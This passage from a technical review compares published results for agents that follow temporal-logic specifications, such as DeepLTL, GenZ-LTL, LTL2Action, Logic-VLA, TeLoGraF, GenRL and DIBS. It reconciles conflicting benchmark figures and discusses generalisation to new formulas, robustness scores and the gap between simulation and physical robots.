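| ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL study | 57% | 91% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv, *SpecRLBench* | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| ZoneEnv-NM, five tasks without the trap, StructLTL study | 59% | 92% | 96% |

In ZoneEnv, competing groups' results largely agree. DeepLTL scored 92% and 93% in its creators' tests and 91% and 84% in tests by Guo's group. GenZ-LTL scored 98% and 99% in its creators' tests and 96% in their competitors' tests. This is the closest these comparisons come to independent replication.

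In LetterWorld, Abate and colleagues measured 98% for DeepLTL, 11 to 15 points more than Guo's group did. Most of this gap is probably because Guo's group ran DeepLTL deterministically, which can trap it in loops on a small grid, whereas Jackermeier and Abate sampled its actions. Such loops should be less common in ZoneEnv, where the robot rarely returns to exactly the same position and speed, and the gap between the groups is indeed smaller there.

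The groups also disagree about speed. On short ZoneEnv formulas, Guo and colleagues found DeepLTL faster than GenZ-LTL, at 220 steps per success compared with 255. On the five ZoneEnv-NM tasks without the trap, Jackermeier and colleagues found GenZ-LTL the fastest, at 140 steps compared with 163 for StructLTL and 211 for DeepLTL. The environments and formulas differ between the two studies, and Jackermeier and colleagues wrote their own implementation. Still, GenZ-LTL looked faster in their tests than in those of its creators, which counts against the suspicion that they neglected their rivals' method.

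Results are harder to reconcile on tasks that ask the robot to settle in one colour. In the GenZ-LTL study, GenZ-LTL averaged 8,136 accepting visits over 10,000 steps (81%) on such a task, ahead of DeepLTL with 7,337. In the StructLTL study, GenZ-LTL averaged 412 visits over 1,000 steps (41%) on "settle in red for ever", behind DeepLTL with 563 and StructLTL with 646. The drive to the zone takes up a larger share of a short episode, but it lasts only about a hundred steps, which is too few to explain the drop.

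Differences in training may explain some of the remaining gap. StructLTL and DeepLTL trained on lists that require the robot to stay in a colour for 30 or 60 steps, while GenZ-LTL trained only on reaching places. Guo and colleagues also averaged only over episodes without a violation, and their deterministic agents are less likely to drift out of a zone than agents that sample each movement, as StructLTL's do. Running both tests with both ways of choosing actions would show how much each factor matters.

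### LTL2Action in 2021 and in 2026

The largest conflict is over LTL2Action. In 2021, its graph network earned a total reward of 0.98 on avoidance sequences of six steps, twice the depth it had trained on, but in *SpecRLBench* it succeeded on 1% of the out-of-distribution formulas in the same grid. The difference in metrics does not explain the gap, because a total reward of 0.98 implies a success rate of at least 98%.

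Unlike the 2021 sequences, the 2026 test formulas mix "until" with "eventually", often forbid two letters at once, and sometimes add a parallel task. Because LTL2Action reads a formula's syntax directly, these changes are larger for it than for a method that receives only subgoals. LTL2Action had done better than DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL on the plain chains of "eventually" in the GenZ-LTL study.

Length cannot be the main cause, though, because LTL2Action failed on about 40% of the short in-distribution formulas in *SpecRLBench*, whereas the original 2021 agent scored 0.98 on newly drawn formulas from its own generator. The other reruns found similar success rates of 52% to 67% on short formulas in both environments. Two rival groups therefore report similar results, but both used LTL2Action as a baseline for their own methods, and neither had a reason to tune it as carefully as its creators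 did.

The training formulas also differ. The 2021 formulas included parallel sequences, but Jackermeier and colleagues trained LTL2Action on single sequences, as did Abate and colleagues in LetterWorld. In LetterWorld, it succeeded in only 57% of episodes on formulas that offer a choice of three sequences of three steps. An agent that could reliably carry out one such sequence would only need to pick one and ignore the others. The 2021 agent managed six steps, so this agent either handled the "or" between sequences incorrectly or had not learned single sequences as well as the 2021 agent had.

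*SpecRLBench* is less clear about the training. Guo and colleagues give the network sizes, learning rate and number of training steps, but not the formulas they trained LTL2Action on. They state that all the baselines received a reward of 1 for achieving a "reach" subgoal and −1 for touching an "avoid" subgoal. LTL2Action has no subgoals, and its original reward depends on the whole formula. If they changed its reward, they tested a different method from the 2021 original.

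Two LTL2Action results from the same researchers also suggest that the set-up varied. In the GenZ-LTL study, LTL2Action succeeded on 62% of the short LetterWorld formulas and took 27 steps per success. In *SpecRLBench*, it succeeded on 59% of a similar list and took 6.5 steps per success, but 28% of its episodes were still undecided after 75 steps.

Most of the drop is therefore more likely due to weaker or different training than to graph networks being unable to process long formulas. Someone could test this by training LTL2Action in the *SpecRLBench* code with the 2021 generator and reward, then running it on the benchmark's six-step sequences with one forbidden letter per step, which have the same form as the 2021 depth test. A score near 98% would mean that the new code trains the agent properly and that the choice of training and test formulas caused the drop. A much lower score would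 suggest a problem with the tuning or the implementation, and the 2026 figures for LTL2Action would then be weak evidence of how well its design generalises.

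## Agents trained on demonstrations, and tests outside simulation

The agents compared so far learned from rewards in simulators that can run millions of episodes. Other methods train a network to imitate trajectories that satisfy formulas. An agent that learns from rewards can practise a new formula in every episode, but an imitator can train only on the formulas in its data set, and each formula needs a trajectory that satisfies it.

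Several of these methods use signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time limits to LTL. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a number, as in "altitude at least 2 metres", and its operators have time intervals, so F with the interval [0, 20] means "at some point in the next 20 seconds". The numbers also allow a robustness score, which is positive if a trajectory satisfies the formula, negative if it violates it, and further from zero the wider the margin.

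For example, this formula tells a drone to climb to 2 metres within 20 seconds and not to go beyond x = 5 for a minute:

$$\mathsf{F}_{[0,20]}(z \ge 2) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}_{[0,60]}(x \le 5)$$

An "eventually" formula gets the score of its best moment, an "always" formula gets the score of its worst, and an "and" formula gets the lower score of its two parts. If the drone climbs to 2.6 metres in time and never goes beyond x = 4.9, the parts score 0.6 and 0.1, so the whole formula scores 0.1.

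### A drone that receives a sentence and a formula

*Logic-VLA* builds on π0.5, a vision-language-action model that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. The instruction gives the task, and an STL formula adds requirements on how the drone carries it out.

The researchers recorded 3,000 simulated drone flights in ten warehouses. The flights covered six tasks, each requiring the drone to reach target regions in a given order. After recording the flights, the researchers made 90 formula templates by nesting "eventually" and "always" up to three deep and joining the results with "and" and "or". They filled the templates with random time intervals and random limits on the drone's x, y and z position. A monitoring program then found flights that clearly satisfied or violated each formula. It paired a satisfying flight with a violating one if both had the same task, the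 same warehouse and similar starting positions.

This produced 8,886 satisfying examples for 1,224 formulas from 87 of the templates, and 13,494 pairs. One flight can serve as an example for many formulas, so fewer flights need to be recorded. But a formula that requires a detour no recorded flight made has no example.

A graph network encodes the formula. Before it is connected to the robot model, it learns to predict the robustness score of a given flight for a given formula. Training the robot model then has two stages. In the first, the model imitates the satisfying flights. In the second, it learns from the pairs by adjusting the quantity

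$$\Delta = \beta\,(q^{+} - q^{-})$$

Here q⁺ measures how much better the model reproduces the satisfying flight than it did at the end of the first stage, q⁻ measures the same for the violating flight, and β sets the scale. Training pushes Δ towards a fixed target. Δ would also grow if the model got worse at both flights, but more so at the violating one, so training adds a penalty whenever the model reproduces the satisfying flight less well than before.

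The researchers tested the model on formulas from training, on templates from training with new numbers, and on three templates held out of all training. They ran ten flights for each combination of task, warehouse and formula.

| Test formulas | Flights | Satisfied the formula: no formula given | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Completed the task: no formula given | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
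| Seen in training | 600 | 41.3% | 61.7% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| New numbers | 990 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| New templates | 560 | 56.8% | 64.5% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

The full method satisfied 82% of the formulas with new templates, about the same share as for seen formulas. But the new ones were easier to satisfy by accident: the policy that never received a formula satisfied 57% of them, compared with 41% of the seen ones. Relative to that policy, the full method cut violations by 69% on seen formulas, 50% on formulas with new numbers and 58% on formulas with new templates. So some of what it learned is specific to the training formulas, but most of it carries over to new ones.

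The table also doesn't show how often the drone both satisfied the formula and completed the task. With new templates, that share could be anywhere from 69.5% to 82%. The two goals can conflict. When the researchers replaced the second stage with direct maximisation of the robustness score, at its stronger setting, the drone satisfied 81.8% of the formulas from new templates but completed the task in only 42% of flights.

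Another comparison was between using the graph network and writing the formula into the text instruction. The graph network scored 82.0% against 66.5% on seen formulas and 74.8% against 70.1% on formulas with new numbers, so much of its advantage may come from fitting the training formulas more closely. This comparison did not include the new templates.

*Logic-VLA* is meant to handle new formulas from the same distribution as its training formulas, and its tests go little beyond that. The three held-out templates come from the same list of 90 as the training templates and combine the same operators. No test uses deeper nesting or more requirements than the training formulas. The encoder has no symbol for "until", so it cannot directly encode an avoid clause that ends when the drone reaches a goal, as in "not yellow until green". Every requirement concerns the drone's own coordinates, and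 the encoder reserves one slot for each measured quantity. A requirement on a new quantity, such as the distance to a person, would face the same obstacle as a new proposition in LTL2Action.

Other recent work uses formulas that refer to objects. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) gives a vision-language-action policy its whole task as a formula, with propositions such as "object 1 is on object 2" or "the drawer is closed". *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) starts from demonstrations of single behaviours, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, and uses a formula only at run time to combine them. The second approach resembles training on single subgoals, because its demonstrations contain no temporal structure that the policy could overfit.

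### Planning a whole trajectory from a formula

The graph network in *Logic-VLA* comes from the planner in *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025), which was trained on a much larger set of formulas. The planner takes a formula and a starting state and generates a complete trajectory by flow matching, which turns random noise into a sample in many small steps.

Meng and Fan wrote four formula templates: reach one goal, reach some subset of the goals, reach goals in a strict order, and reach some goals before others. The formulas can also include obstacles to avoid at all times, except for some of the "subset" formulas. They generated 10,000 formulas per template in each of five simulated environments, or 200,000 in total, and used an optimiser or a search algorithm to produce two satisfying trajectories per formula. They used four fifths of the formulas for training and the rest for validation.

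In a version of ZoneEnv with a car-like robot, the planner satisfied 97% of the training formulas and 45% of the validation formulas. For each formula, it generated 1,024 trajectories, and a program kept the one with the highest robustness score. So for the other 55% of the validation formulas, none of the 1,024 trajectories satisfied the formula, although the optimiser had found a solution to each of these formulas.

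These validation formulas come from the same generator as the training formulas, so they are in-distribution in the sense used for reinforcement learning agents. LTL2Action's graph network, in contrast, had near-perfect scores on newly drawn formulas. One likely reason is that the planner trained on the same 32,000 formulas per environment a thousand times over, whereas LTL2Action drew a new one each episode. The tasks also differ. In *TeLoGraF*, the formula contains the coordinates and size of every goal and obstacle, so a new formula is also a new map, and a low score could result from trouble with the logic, the geometry, or both.

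Most encoders did well on the single-goal template, which also requires the planner to read coordinates. Scores on the other three templates were fairly low in three of the five environments, including the car-like one. Geometry alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, though visiting several places within set times also makes the driving harder.

To test out-of-distribution formulas, Meng and Fan duplicated random parts of the validation formulas, for example turning "A and B" into "A and B and B". This leaves the meaning unchanged, so with an ideal encoder the trajectories would be equally good. All the encoders got worse as the number of copies rose. The two that follow the syntax tree declined less than a GRU and a transformer that read the formula as a string, and in most cases they scored higher on the altered formulas than the GRU and transformer did on the originals.

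The test measures whether irrelevant changes in a formula's form affect the encoder, which matters because people can write one requirement in many ways. But a program could delete the copies before the planner receives the formula, much as LTL2Action simplifies each formula with Spot. The test includes no formula with a new meaning, such as a longer sequence than any in training. Meng and Fan acknowledge that the planner performs worse on complex formulas and on ones far from the training data.

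### Predicting the policy for the next task

In a third design, the agent receives no formula when it acts. Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024) study families of tasks numbered by an index in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*. In their main example, a two-jointed arm moves a tower of blocks from one place to another. Task 0 is to move the top block, task 1 is to move the next one down, and so on. Only the positions in the formula change from task to task, and its structure stays the same, so a higher index doesn't mean a longer formula.

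Their method, GenRL, learns how the policy should change from one index to the next. If w is any weight in the policy network for task i, the weight for the next task is

$$w_{i+1} = \kappa_1 w_i + \kappa_0$$

Each weight has its own κ₁ and κ₀, which GenRL learns from rewards on a few training tasks. Repeating the step gives a policy for any index. Going far beyond the training tasks is risky because repeated steps can make a weight much larger. If κ₁ is 1.1 and κ₀ is 0, the weight is 2.6 times its original size after ten steps and 6.7 times after twenty.

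GenRL trained on moving the top four blocks of an eight-block tower and then also moved the bottom four. A task counted as solved if the policy succeeded in more than 90% of 1,000 test runs. In another set of families, a simulated car visits one to five places in order, and its starting point and the places shift to the right as the task's index in the family rises. GenRL trained on six tasks in each family.

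| Places to visit in order | Unseen tasks solved, no obstacle | Unseen tasks solved, with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the six training tasks had indices 0 to 5 and the 13 other solved tasks came directly after them, the last solved task would have index 18. The decline with longer sequences is partly due to the 90% threshold, because a policy that visits five places must succeed at each about 98% of the time to pass, compared with 90% for a single place.

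The counts are also the best of five taken at different points in training, which makes the method look better than it is. In a simpler family of tasks, where only the starting point changed, GenRL solved 116 unseen tasks after 200 rounds of training, 15 after 800 and 109 after 1,000. Someone who had to choose when to stop without testing on the unseen tasks could easily have stopped at 800.

Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026), in *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, attribute such instability to the way GenRL combines rewards from many tasks, which can pull the same κ values in different directions. Their method, DIBS, first trains a separate "teacher" policy for each training task. It then fits κ₀ and κ₁ by behavioural cloning (learning to copy recorded actions), so that the predicted policies choose the same actions as the teachers.

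Two teachers may solve similar tasks with very different weights, in which case no single rule can connect them. DIBS therefore penalises each teacher for differing from the one before it. Without this penalty, the best run in a drone environment solved 3 unseen tasks instead of 26.

Across all the benchmarks, DIBS solved 3.82 times as many training tasks as GenRL and 6.19 times as many unseen ones. It also solved 3.04 times as many unseen tasks as VariBAD, the strongest of the other methods, though VariBAD was slightly better when there was only one place to visit. Since DIBS can have solved at most 100% of the unseen tasks, GenRL solved at most 16% and VariBAD at most a third. The ratios do not show what share DIBS itself solved.

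DIBS always trained on the first and last task of a family, so every unseen task lay between two it had trained on. In the drone environment, the last index must have been at least 27 for 26 unseen tasks to fit in between. The result is therefore evidence that DIBS can generalize to tasks within its training range. The evidence for generalizing beyond the largest trained index comes from GenRL's tower and the other 2024 experiments.

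Generalizing beyond the training tasks is harder in principle when the right behaviour changes abruptly. Suppose the starting point moves steadily to the right below an obstacle from one task to the next, so that the car should pass the obstacle on the left in the earlier tasks and on the right in the later ones. GenRL can learn where to switch only between alternatives that the formula names, such as two intermediate places. Here the formula names only the goal and the obstacle, so GenRL fits one rule to all the tasks and often sends the car round the same side every time. A variant of DIBS groups the teachers' routes and fits a separate rule to each group, which lets the car change sides. Neither method could predict a switch that first becomes necessary after the last training task.

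### Physical robots

*Logic-VLA*, *TeLoGraF*, GenRL and DIBS all ran in simulation, as did PlatoLTL's robot arm. Liu and colleagues demonstrated their skill-transfer algorithm on a physical four-legged robot, but a brief literature search found no trial counts for other formula-following agents on real machines. The search was too narrow to rule them out, and it did not cover reports from agents in everyday use.

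The simulations leave out some difficulties of a real trial. In *Logic-VLA*, the program moves the drone by sending new positions to the simulator, and the check of whether the flight satisfied the formula uses the position reported by the simulator. Meng and Fan score the planner's trajectory, so a robot that followed it imprecisely could still hit an obstacle. They recommend a safety filter or a backup policy for any real use.

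For formulas about position, the robustness score can account for sensor error. If the measured coordinates are never off by more than 0.2 metres, the score is never off by more than 0.2 either, because "and", "or", "eventually" and "always" only take the largest or smallest of the margins. A flight that scores above 0.2 on the measured positions therefore satisfied the formula, and one that scores below −0.2 violated it. A trial with a real drone could report the flights in between as undecided. An LTL proposition such as "the agent is in the green zone" is only true or false, so a formula built from such propositions has no similar score to show when a detector is close to making a mistake.
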